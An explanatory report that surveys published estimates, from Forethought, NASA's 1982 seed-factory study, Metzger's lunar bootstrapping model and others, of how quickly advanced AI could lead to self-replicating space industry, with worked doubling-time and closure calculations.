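# Published Estimates of the Time from Transformative AI to Large-Scale Space Industry in the Solar System

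## What is being estimated, and why doubling time matters so much

In-system space industry means mining, energy capture and manufacturing off Earth but within the solar system. Very little of it exists in 2026. People build satellites and probes on the ground and launch them, and no machine in space can copy itself from local materials. Some writers on AI and on space think advanced AI could change this. Their published estimates of how long the change would take range from a year or two after the AI arrives to centuries or more.

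Labour connects transformative AI to large-scale space industry. Machines today need people to run and repair them, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI and dextrous robots could remove that limit. Factories could then make the robots, power plants and chips needed for more factories, and production could double many times before scarce natural resources held it back. They call this an industrial explosion.

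### Where the clock starts and stops

Published estimates measure the time from different kinds of AI. Transformative AI, the broadest term, is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

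Writers use "AGI" especially loosely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, stays close to the definition above, writing of AI that "can do the cognitive work humans do". MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) gives the typical definition as beating the best human at any cognitive task, but adds that some of the think tank's own scholars believe AGI already exists under looser definitions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, complained in an 80,000 Hours interview that the concept has become "more and more watered down".

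The difference that matters most for space is whether the definition of AGI includes physical labour. Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, counts the automation of physical labour as part of the transition to AGI in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), while MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition covers only non-physical tasks. Their interval can therefore start before capable robots exist, in which case it includes the years people spend developing them. Davidson's interval starts once robots are already at work, so it would be shorter than theirs even if they all agreed on when every event would happen.

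The estimated period ends at a milestone that varies by author, from a self-sustaining factory to an off-world economy larger than Earth's or the capture of most of the Sun's light.

### The formula

Suppose that growth in space, once it gets going, proceeds at a steady pace. The interval T is then

T = start-up delay + doubling time × log₂(final size / initial size)

The start-up delay runs from the AI starting point to the start of self-sustaining growth in space. It includes developing the robots, testing equipment in vacuum and dust, launching the first load and getting permission for all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the early stage of an industrial explosion on Earth to be "relatively gradual", because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

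The doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or an economy's physical output, takes to double. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of final to initial size. A thousandfold increase takes about 10 doublings, a millionfold increase about 20 and a billionfold increase about 30.

The length of the growth phase depends only logarithmically on the starting and final sizes, so errors in them have relatively little effect. Setting the final size a thousand times too high adds about ten doublings. But the length is directly proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time that is ten times too long makes the whole growth phase ten times too long.

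The formula also helps clarify what a published number refers to. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why humanity has seen no signs of alien civilisations, places "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" roughly 50 to 200 years away and calls the figure heuristic. This figure differs from T in two ways. It counts from the present day, so it includes the years until advanced AI arrives. Its threshold is the ability to maintain and extend industry off the home planet through AI-run repair and replication, which is about where the start-up delay ends and growth begins, so it includes none of the doublings that would make the industry large.

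### Forty-four doublings

Energy use is a convenient measure of size. Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts. The Sun puts out about 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much, so growing to match it would take about 44 doublings. Capturing a sizeable share of that output would take a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. With no start-up delay, 44 doublings take under two years if each lasts two weeks, 44 years if each lasts a year, and about 1,300 years at the 30-year doubling time of recent economic growth.

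This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It is not evidence that machines in space could double in two weeks or a year, or that anyone would continue to the forty-fourth doubling.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use would take to grow to the Sun's total output. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the Sun's output and present energy use is 30.6, and dividing that by the annual growth rate gives the time in years. They get about 3,000 years at 1% growth, 1,000 at 3% and 200 at 15%. World energy use grew 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, doubling about every 32 years. The 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI, a sector that used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the 200-year figure depends on that sector growing at the same pace until it far exceeds all other energy use.

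They also cite the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who calculated in 1964 that if humanity's energy use grew 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's full output in 3,200 years. World energy use has more than tripled since then, but at the same growth rate the calculated time is only about 140 years shorter, which illustrates how little the initial size matters.

| Doubling time | All sunlight that reaches Earth (13 doublings) | The Sun's whole output (44 doublings) | The Sun's whole output, starting from one megawatt (68 doublings) |
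|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| One year | 13 years | 44 years | 68 years |
| 30 years | 390 years | 1,300 years | 2,050 years |

The 13-doubling column marks the rough limit of growth on Earth. By then energy use equals all the sunlight that falls on the planet, and on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures one or two more doublings from sources such as fusion would release enough waste heat to heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The remaining 30 or so doublings have to happen off Earth.

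The last column counts doublings from a seed factory, the first set of equipment sent from Earth, from which the rest of a space industry would grow. The 44-doubling sum instead starts from all of present human industry, which is on Earth. Starting from a one-megawatt seed factory adds 24 doublings, though that size is only illustrative. Continued shipments from Earth would reduce the number of doublings needed.

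The weakest assumption here is probably that the doubling time stays constant. If it changes, the total time is the sum of the individual doubling times. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 44 doublings take about ten years instead of 44. Davidson illustrates growth after AGI with a more extreme curve, a hyperbola in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling on that curve takes a year, any number of doublings fits within two years. Nothing physical can follow it for long, and he expects growth to stop at the ultimate limits of technology. His own guesses for the doubling time are about 30 years in recent history, about one year for physical capital soon after AGI, and weeks at the limit of technology. The three rows of the table therefore roughly correspond to his past, near future and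 far future. Growth could also slow towards the end, as the most accessible material runs out.

The start-up delay makes up a larger share of the total time when doublings are faster. A ten-year delay is about 85% of the interval to a Dyson swarm if machines double every two weeks, less than a fifth if they double every year, and under 1% at the historical rate. Two people who both expect very fast growth can still differ by a decade over how long robots, rockets and permits will take, and that accounts for nearly all of the difference between their estimates.

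### Why anyone wants the number

The length of this interval matters partly because of space law. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), thinks good proposals for governing expansion into space could win support if the relevant parties discussed them seriously. They don't, and he presumes this is because they consider a very fast move into space in the next 10 to 30 years "vanishingly unlikely", though he cites no survey of their views. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If large-scale space industry soon follows transformative AI, rules that diplomats write with a few asteroid-mining companies in mind could end up governing the whole solar system.

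MacAskill's suggested remedies include restrictions that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. How much warning that gives depends on the doubling time. If Earth's economy stands still in the meantime, the space economy needs between six and seven doublings to grow from 1% to parity. That takes about two centuries with 30-year doublings and about three months with two-week doublings. With one-year doublings it takes under seven years, which is tight for a treaty but perhaps workable.

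Davidson is concerned with the balance of power between countries. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took control of the rest could dominate all others economically without attacking anyone. He calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument. The shift in power would be most dramatic if a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. That would require a winner-takes-all dynamic, and he leaves open whether one exists, since rivals who anticipated this might insist on their share.

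The argument still holds without such a dynamic. Suppose a technological lead has given the United States 90% of world output. Normally the lead would be temporary, because once technology reached its limits the United States would have nothing new to discover and other countries would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, matching its technology would no longer be enough for them to match its output. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a precedent. It expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and the modern state still draws strength from that land.

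How long a lead has to last also depends on the doubling time. Suppose two countries start with identical seed factories, one a year before the other. When the second country begins, the first country's industry is about 2% larger with 30-year doublings, twice as large with one-year doublings, and about 67 million times as large with two-week doublings. Notes to a Forethought podcast episode list other advantages of going first, including access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from failed attempts. All of this assumes that other countries do not intervene. Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside, but a rival who expected two-week doublings would have strong reason to intervene early.

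### The engineering nobody has done

Remarkably little work has gone into estimating this number, given its consequences. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that almost nobody has worked out how hard specific technologies would be to develop for a stated level of AI. As an example of the usual style, they cite a passage in which Cotra expects "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that builds products by placing molecules precisely) a year or two after a large population of superhuman AIs gets to work. Denain and Ho split such claims in two. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research. The half they call missing is that enough capable AIs could then build such things in a couple of years.

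They propose picking a technology and defining it concretely, stating what the AI can do (how many copies there are, how fast they run, what machinery they control), and then estimating the time or resources the AI would need. The nearest existing literature is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether and how a technology that does not yet exist could be built. The only public example they can name that adds explicit assumptions about AI is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. He finds that the system could double on a timescale of weeks.

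Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by considering a billion AIs at the level of top human experts instead. If those AIs could build something within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but it would at least be clear what people disagree about.

They defend exploratory engineering with past successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead of time. They admit to choosing these cases because they worked. The gaps of 41 and 19 years are also a reason for caution about dates, because a sound design can show that a short doubling time is physically possible without showing how long the start-up delay will be.

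Engineering models of seed factories and studies of physical limits are mainly evidence about the doubling time in space, while economic growth models are mainly evidence about the doubling time of an automated economy on Earth. Design studies of Dyson swarms cover the last and largest doublings. AI scenarios and forecasts give dates, extrapolations assume that present growth rates continue, and the slow spread of earlier technologies helps estimate the start-up delay. Few of these sources directly estimate the interval from advanced AI to large-scale space industry. Many of the figures therefore have to combine one author's delay or doubling time with a milestone that the author never used.

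## Engineering models of a seed factory on the Moon

A factory's doubling time is roughly its own mass divided by the mass of machinery it makes in a year, so a 100-tonne factory that makes 100 tonnes of factory equipment a year doubles annually. Engineers who design seed factories try to estimate, from real equipment, how heavy the smallest useful set of mining, refining and assembly machines would be and how fast it could turn lunar soil into parts. Starting with a seed saves on launches, since landing a whole industry on the Moon would cost far too much.

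### NASA's 100-tonne factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the classic design, which came out of a 1980 summer study run by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education. A 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the floor and haul soil to chemical plants, which extract metals and other elements. Other machines cast and laser-cut parts, which robots assemble into more machines. A roof of solar cells supplies 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, the factory is a disc 120 metres across that grows outwards from its edge.

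The team did not calculate the factory's one-year replication time. They chose it, along with a mass of 100 tonnes, as a trial value, then estimated the equipment needed to make 100 tonnes of factory a year. The component masses add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is consistent with the trial mass. The factory would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power, a 24-fold range. The team called the numbers crude estimates for a proof of principle.

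Freitas and Gilbreath give an output of about a million tonnes a year after 20 calendar years and about 4 billion after 36, the latter being roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. The study states these times as 10 and 18 working years, and its table equates each working year with two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night. The figures assume perfect cooperation, in which every machine on the Moon helps to build the next unit and each new machine starts contributing at once. If each factory builds only its own copy, output after 20 calendar years is about 51,000 tonnes a year, and reaching 4 billion takes about 52 calendar years. The doubling time is about 1.4 calendar years with perfect cooperation and two years without it.

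The available land would also eventually limit growth. About 3 billion seeds would cover the entire Moon. Well before that, factories in the middle of the complex would be surrounded, with no room to add copies. Two participants in the study showed that growth would then slow from exponential to quadratic. The team proposed leaving transport channels through the complex so that the inner factories could keep supplying the edge.

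One of the period's bolder proposals, in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), has a small lunar plant copy itself in 90 days, with about four tonnes of hard-to-make parts from Earth. Six more doublings in under two years then raise the amount of material sent into space from 4,700 to 300,000 tonnes a year.

### Starting with a factory that cannot copy itself

At the launch prices of around 2010, sending a 100-tonne lunar seed just to low Earth orbit would have cost about $4 billion. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), all at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, proposed a lighter seed in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. Their approach, which they call bootstrapping, starts with a set of machines too limited to copy itself and improves it over several generations while Earth supplies whatever the Moon can't yet make.

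The second generation of machines is worse than the first, which comes from Earth, because it is made of poor lunar alloys. Metzger and colleagues compare the process to starting with the technology of the 1700s and working forward to the 2000s. They expect it to go much faster than it did on Earth, since engineers already know how to make almost everything involved.

| Generation | Who runs the robots | Robot intelligence | What the industry can make | Electronics |
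|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | People, by remote control or on site | Insect | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines |
| 2.0 | People, by remote control | Lizard | The same, in larger amounts | Arrive as complete boxes |
| 2.5 | People, by remote control | Lizard | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals | Crude components made locally, boxes from Earth |
| 3.0 | People, with trials of autonomy | Lizard | More chemicals, simple fabrics | Circuit boards made locally, chips from Earth |
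| 4.0 | Robots, under close supervision | Mouse | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | Last large imports of chips |
| 5.0 | Robots, under loose supervision | Mouse | Robots and spacecraft, on a large scale | Chips made locally |
| 6.0 | Robots, almost alone | Monkey | Everything it needs | All made locally |

The animal levels come from the roboticist Hans Moravec. An insect-level robot follows fixed responses, and a lizard-level one recognises objects by what they are for. Mouse-level robots learn from success and failure, and monkey-level ones keep a mental model of the world and of other agents. Moravec expected lizard-level robots by 2020, mouse-level by 2030, monkey-level by 2040 and human-level abstract reasoning by 2050. AI systems already reason abstractly in 2026, so his dates are a poor guide. Handling objects and repairing machines are the abilities that matter most for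 this plan.

At first, people on Earth operate the robots. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to get to the Moon and back, so operators work in a simulation of the site and the robots copy their actions. Remote operation needs more paid operators as the industry grows, and the signal delay makes it impractical in the asteroid belt. The robots therefore have to become autonomous before the industry gets large. Metzger and colleagues think mouse-level robots would be enough to finish the work on the Moon, although their table puts the final generation at monkey level.

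### The spreadsheet and its results

The model is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time. The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots for assembly and maintenance. It draws 64 kilowatts, and each hour it takes in 20 kilograms of soil and makes four kilograms of parts.

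Machines made from poor materials have to be heavier, so the model multiplies their mass by a "crudeness factor" of 2.5 in generations 2.0 and 2.5 and 1.5 in generation 3.0. The equipment runs 70% of the time, which requires a site near a lunar pole with almost constant sunlight. On these numbers, one set makes about 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, enough to replace its own mass in about four months or to build one of the heavier second-generation sets in nine. Metzger and colleagues conclude that each set builds at most two new ones a year.

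The paper assumes that each generation lasts two years. If the first equipment lands in year zero, generation 4.0 is ready in year 8 and generation 6.0 in year 12. The biologist Alex Tolley uses the same timeline in an essay on the model, *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017). The paper's own abstract gives a longer estimate of about 20 years for its cheapest case.

In the slower case, the Moon receives 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth and ends up with 156 tonnes and 60 humanoid robots. The factories run at half capacity on average, which leaves time for experiments, for technical improvements and for slow robots to catch up on assembly. In the faster case, the factories run at full capacity, and the Moon receives 41 tonnes from Earth and ends up with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and up to 100,000 robots. Halving the production rate makes the final industry about 256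 times smaller, a difference of eight doublings. Metzger and colleagues describe the slower case as eight years behind the faster one, which fits a doubling time of about one year at full capacity.

The model's results are very sensitive to some inputs. Cutting the factory's running time from 70% to 40%, the figure for a site far from the poles, reduces growth more than tenfold. Printing speed affects the timetable even more. The model assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial machines of the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those lower speeds, a generation could take ten years instead of two.

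Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the next generation has to reproduce them as well. Metzger and colleagues put the minimum replication time at about three months for a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour. This looks like an arithmetic error, because a printer running 70% of the time at that speed needs nearly six months to make its own weight, and well over a year once the crudeness factor applies. They propose printing moulds and casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which they think could easily reach one kilogram an hour.

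Slow robots would mainly make the programme more expensive. If assembly takes three times as long as expected, the programme needs more robots from Earth early on, and the landed mass in the faster case rises from 41 to 83 tonnes. The planners could avoid this increase by extending the programme by six to eight years.

### From the Moon to the asteroid belt

Generation 5.0 sets aside material for six spacecraft, which carry 72 tonnes of machinery and robots to the asteroid belt. The spacecraft need about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, a small fraction of what the lunar plants make by then. Metzger and colleagues want to move to the belt early because the Moon's polar ice is limited and the asteroids hold far more of every resource.

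They base their figures for the following decades on energy use. Generation 5.0 uses about 10¹⁵ joules a year, compared with 10²⁰ for the United States. If the industry's energy use triples every year, it passes that of the United States within 11 years, reaches a million times the US level 12 years later, and reaches a billion times that level after another decade. Since generation 5.0 arrives in year 10, these milestones fall about 21, 33 and 43 years after the first landing. Even a billion times US energy use is less than a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output.

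The assumption that industry in the asteroid belt would triple every year is the weakest part of the paper. Tripling every year means doubling about every seven and a half months, which is faster than the industry grows on the Moon. At that rate, each set of equipment builds two more every year, the top of the paper's range, with no losses. The spreadsheet stops at generation 6.0 and does not model mining in the asteroid belt, where sunlight is weaker and metals and ices lie far apart. Tolley estimates that after 50 years of such growth the machines would contain 1% of the belt's mass, and would use up the rest within another decade. He also doubts that enough people would be there to use the output, because populating space would probably take centuries.

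### Metzger's later estimates

Metzger has since lengthened his estimate of the lunar phase, to two to four decades in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) and to 30 to 40 years in *Economic Pathways to Space Mining*, slides from about 2017. His estimate of the growth after that is almost unchanged, with industry reaching a million times US industrial capacity after 20 years in the asteroid belt and a billion times ten years later. The estimated time from the start to a million times US capacity therefore rose from about 33 years to between 50 and 60.

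In the 2016 paper, Metzger cautioned that the original model might prove "far too simplistic" if hardware failed with nobody there to repair it. Robots at the time couldn't diagnose and fix other robots, and a replacement from Earth might break in the same way. He therefore assumed that astronauts at a lunar outpost would work alongside the machines. He estimated that the outpost and the industry together would cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. He also added a preliminary stage that lasts until political leaders agree to pay.

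Metzger later compared three scenarios for space development in a Twitter thread. The blog post *Rapid bootstrapping for faster ignition of off-Earth industry development* summarises the thread and names two of the scenarios. In the slow-growth scenario, space agencies develop technology and private companies gradually build profitable businesses on it. In rapid bootstrapping, which Metzger prefers, governments, citizens' movements or rich individuals pay for the industry before it can make a profit. The post gives no dates for any of the three scenarios, but the comparison shows that his estimate of 20 to 40 years depends on this early funding and would not apply if space industry had to be profitable at each step.

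More recent proposals focus more on what to ship than on how fast a factory could copy itself. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a system that makes structures, batteries and simple robots from lunar soil but keeps importing processors and precision parts. The same blog's *A vision for industry on the Moon* covers a guide to the lunar economy that targets large-scale manufacturing from 2035 and self-sufficiency at a later stage. eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) reports Elon Musk's plan to ship large amounts of equipment to the Moon and have robots build automated factories there, so SpaceX may not want a minimal seed. A larger first shipment would save a few doublings and might let the builders skip the crude early generations. The 2013 spreadsheet still seems to be the most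 explicit public model of how a lunar industry would grow.

### Has any economy grown this fast?

In *Space Settlements and Extraterrestrial Resources* (*Space Solar Power Review*, 1982), Gordon Woodcock, an engineer at Boeing, objected that no economy had ever grown at anything like the rates in the bootstrapping proposals of the 1970s and early 1980s. The fastest growth he knew of was Japan's, at roughly 10% a year, and some economists thought Japan had managed that only because it could invest in technology already invented elsewhere. He thought the productivity of people limited growth, and he doubted that space would be an exception. He also argued that growth involves much more than how quickly a refinery can produce its own weight in metal.

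These designs would grow much faster than an economy growing 10% a year, which doubles in about seven years. NASA's factory would grow by 41% to 65% a calendar year, and the lunar industry of Metzger and colleagues by about 100%, rising to 200% in the asteroid belt. The plant with a 90-day replication time would grow almost 17-fold in a year.

Part of this objection does not apply to automated labour. If people's productivity limits growth, robots that build robots remove that limit, and no past economy could manufacture its own workers. The Japanese example also supports the opposing view a little, since a lunar industry would copy technology from Earth just as Japan copied it from abroad. Woodcock could reply that this holds only if robots do all the work. If people still have to diagnose breakdowns, as Metzger assumed in 2016, growth again depends on the number of people.

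Automation is a much weaker answer to his point about refineries. The 2013 model is an elaborate version of the calculation he criticised, which compares the mass of machines with their hourly output. It has no term for a process that fails in lunar dust, or for a shortage of one small part that stops everything else. Robots may fix such problems faster than people would, but the doubling time means little until the model includes them.

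Woodcock preferred to treat space manufacturing as a sector of the American economy that draws capital and equipment from Earth. Sectors can grow much faster than whole economies because they take resources from elsewhere. He thought a new sector typically needs two to four decades to become important after becoming self-sufficient. The early generations in the 2013 model resemble such a sector because they rely on Earth for robots and electronics. His objection applies most strongly to the later phase, when shipments from Earth have stopped and growth is supposed to speed up.

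### What advanced AI could shorten

None of these models starts from AGI or superintelligence. Their timelines start when the first equipment lands or when a funded programme begins, and the robots get smarter along the way. Metzger and colleagues do not say how much of their 20 years each cause accounts for. Their figures allow a rough estimate, but the conclusions below are inferences from the model, not their claims.

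Robot intelligence determines how quickly the programme can move from remote control to autonomy, and it also affects assembly and repair. If capable AI and dextrous robots existed at the first landing, the programme would not need a growing workforce of operators, and probably would not need astronauts for repairs. The half-speed case, which pauses production for experiments, improvements and slow assembly, ends up eight years behind the full-speed case. AI could remove most of the assembly delay and some of the delay from experiments and improvements.

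The machines then limit how fast the factory can grow. At the assumed printing speed, building one set of each generation in turn would take about three years. The plan also calls for about 210 tonnes of construction equipment, building materials and spacecraft. A single set would need more than eight years to produce that much, so the factory has to build more sets along the way. With several sets working together, a small self-sufficient industry might be possible four or five years after the first landing. At 2012 printing speeds, it would take 20 years or more, no matter how intelligent the robots were. AI could shorten this stage only by designing lighter or faster machines, and casting is an obvious place to start.

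Greater intelligence does less to speed up launches and shipping. The trip to the Moon takes only days, so deliveries there depend mainly on how many landers exist and how much they carry. The most fuel-efficient route to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, takes about 15 months, and AI can do little to shorten it without better engines or more propellant.

The time needed to learn which designs work is the hardest part to estimate. Metzger wanted to test every new piece of hardware on Earth first, at sites that resemble the Moon, and then keep improving it in lunar conditions. Better simulations could reduce the number of failed designs, and many tests could run at once. But finding out whether a bearing lasts a year in abrasive dust can take most of a year, unless an accelerated test is reliable enough. Much of this testing could happen before the first landing, in which case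 it would add to the start-up delay after AGI and not be counted in the 12 or 20 years.

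## How much of its own equipment a space factory must make

A lunar factory that makes everything except its computer chips can add machines only as fast as chips arrive from Earth. Closure is the share of a factory's own parts and materials, usually measured by mass, that it can make without imports. At 95% closure by mass, each tonne of new equipment contains 50 kilograms of imports. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", by analogy with the vitamin C that people must get from food because their bodies can't make it.

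### What closure covers

*Feasibility*, a section of the NASA study that Freitas and Gilbreath edited, sets out three requirements for the proposed 100-tonne lunar factory. Matter closure means the factory can process every material and shape every part it contains. Energy closure means it generates enough power, in the right forms, to build its own replacement. Information closure means it can control all of this itself. If people or computers on Earth supervise the factory, it lacks full information closure even if it makes every part.

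A factory has parts closure if it can make every piece of every machine in it. It also has to make enough of each piece, and fast enough. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), by Slava Turyshev of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shows how much speed matters by recalculating the output of the first set of machines in the lunar model of Metzger and colleagues. If the printers make 0.1 kilograms an hour, sunlight powers the site 40% of the time and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output drops from 24.5 to 2.2 tonnes a year. The machines then take more than three years to make their own mass, instead of four months.

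### Light parts that need heavy factories

Chips are the standard example of a vitamin part, one that a self-replicating factory imports rather than makes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) estimates that a chip-making machine weighs roughly 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Ellery, an engineer who designs self-replicating machines for the Moon, writes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes. The plant also needs a large stock of reagents, each of which comes from a chemical plant with its own equipment and supplies.

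Some reagents contain elements that are scarce on the Moon. NASA's lunar factory would use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals, but fluorine makes up only 174 parts per million of the soil. The factory could recycle most of the acid, but it would still need more to replace losses and supply each new chemical plant.

Precision bearings weigh little, but making them takes hard alloys, very accurate grinding machines and instruments to check the result. Experiments on Earth have extracted oxygen and mixed metals from simulated lunar soil, but Turyshev lists turning those mixed metals into a reliable engineering alloy as an unsolved problem. He expects early space factories to import bearings, seals, valves, sensors, catalysts and electronics, and to make shielding, paving and simple structures locally.

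Turyshev points out that a factory that makes 99% of its own mass can still depend completely on Earth for the last 1%, so a high closure percentage can be misleading. He requires local output and imports together to supply enough of every essential class of equipment to cover growth and replace what wears out, because extra steel cannot replace a missing motor.

### How imports limit growth

Suppose a stock of machines with mass M grows at a continuous rate g, so that it gains gM tonnes a year. With closure c, the factory makes cgM of that itself and imports (1−c)gM. If rockets can land only L tonnes a year, exponential growth ends when

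(1−c)gM = L, or M = L / ((1−c)g)

After that, the stock grows by L/(1−c) tonnes a year, no matter how large it is or how fast the machines could otherwise copy themselves. The table uses L = 10,000 tonnes a year, which would take 100 landings carrying 100 tonnes each.

| Closure | Most the stock can gain in a year | Stock when the limit applies, one-year doublings | Stock when the limit applies, two-week doublings |
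|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 t | 140,000 t | 5,500 t |
| 99% | 1 million t | 1.4 million t | 55,000 t |
| 99.9% | 10 million t | 14 million t | 550,000 t |

A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches the import limit after about 10 years at 90% closure, 14 years at 99% and 17 years at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the imported share allows only 3.3 more doublings.

In the NASA projection, a lunar factory that makes all its own equipment (full closure) and has perfect cooperation grows to about 3.7 billion tonnes in 36 years. With 10,000 tonnes of imports a year, reaching that size would take about 370 years at 99.9% closure and about 3,700 years at 99%.

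Wear lowers the limit further. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year and their replacements need the same share of imports as the original machines, replacements eventually use up every shipment. At 99% closure, the stock of machines stops growing at 10 million tonnes.

The limit rises if landings increase. An automated economy on Earth could build many more rockets, and the space industry would then eventually grow at the same rate as its deliveries. But doubling landing capacity once allows the stock to double only once more.

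### Where the published percentages come from

The most widely repeated estimate, that a space factory could reach 90% to 96% closure, comes from three studies of space manufacturing from 1979 and 1980. The NASA team cited it, and Freitas and Merkle repeated it 24 years later. But the original studies were about factories that make other products, such as solar cells, not factories that copy themselves. A plant that can make 96% of a solar cell's mass from lunar soil may not be able to make its own furnaces.

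The same distinction applies to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, one of Freitas and Merkle's historical examples. The complex took in iron ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car. That is close to full closure for cars, but it does not show that the complex could make its own presses and machine tools. Their better example is all the factories in the United States, which together can clearly produce more factories. Nobody knows how much smaller a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

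Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated closure for chemical elements. For each element, they worked out how much lunar soil a factory must process to get enough for one kilogram of new factory:

soil needed = share of the element in the product / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

They assumed that the factory recovers 93% of each element in the soil. Lunar soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper would need nearly 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If aluminium replaced the copper, that 1% would need less than 0.2 kilograms of soil. A plant that extracts all the elements from the same soil must process enough to supply whichever element is scarcest relative to the amount needed.

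Freitas and Zachary applied this method to three lists of materials. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry needs 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for full closure. A factory using a shorter list of 28 elements needs 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory, which they estimated would use 18 elements, needs 45. All three can reach more than 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms. They concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest. The two higher figures are probably too low, because recovering 93% of an element present in parts per billion would be very difficult.

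A factory with the right elements must still be able to make the right parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, estimates that the seed contains about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. It does not attempt a rigorous proof of closure, because a full parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work. It argues instead that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most ordinary parts, such as shafts, springs and pipes. The argument does not cover electronics, for which the appendix adds seven tonnes of chip-making equipment, citing a personal communication. That figure is hard to reconcile with Ellery's description of a modern chip plant, although the factory could use much simpler chips.

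Ellery thinks self-replication needs nearly 100% closure, and he tries to reach it by eliminating the parts that are hardest to make. His design replaces transistors with vacuum tubes, which were used in early computers, and builds most other machines around 3D-printed electric motors. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) also finds that it is feasible to make vacuum tubes there but not transistors. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) extends the approach to the whole production chain, from a list of local materials to printing the main components. As of 2016, Ellery's group had built motor prototypes but had not printed a complete motor, and RepRap, the best-known self-copying printer, could print only its own plastic parts.

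Turyshev gives no overall closure figure for an industry, but one of his examples shows how the percentage of mass made locally can overstate the savings in deliveries from Earth. He considers a plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year and imports 10% of their mass. Shipping the goods directly would take 1,000 tonnes of deliveries over ten years. With the plant, Earth still has to send 284 tonnes, including the plant itself, its power supply and its spare parts. If output takes three years to build up, the total rises to 419 tonnes. With these illustrative values, the saving is 58% to 72% rather than the nominal 90%.

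### Could Earth keep sending the chips?

Electronics make up 390 kilograms of the first 7,675-kilogram set in Metzger and colleagues' equipment list, or about 5%. If all the electronics came from Earth and everything else were made on the Moon, closure would be about 95%. But much of the electronics' mass is casings, circuit boards and simple components. If 99% of the electronics by mass could also be made on the Moon, leaving mainly chips to import, closure would reach about 99.95%.

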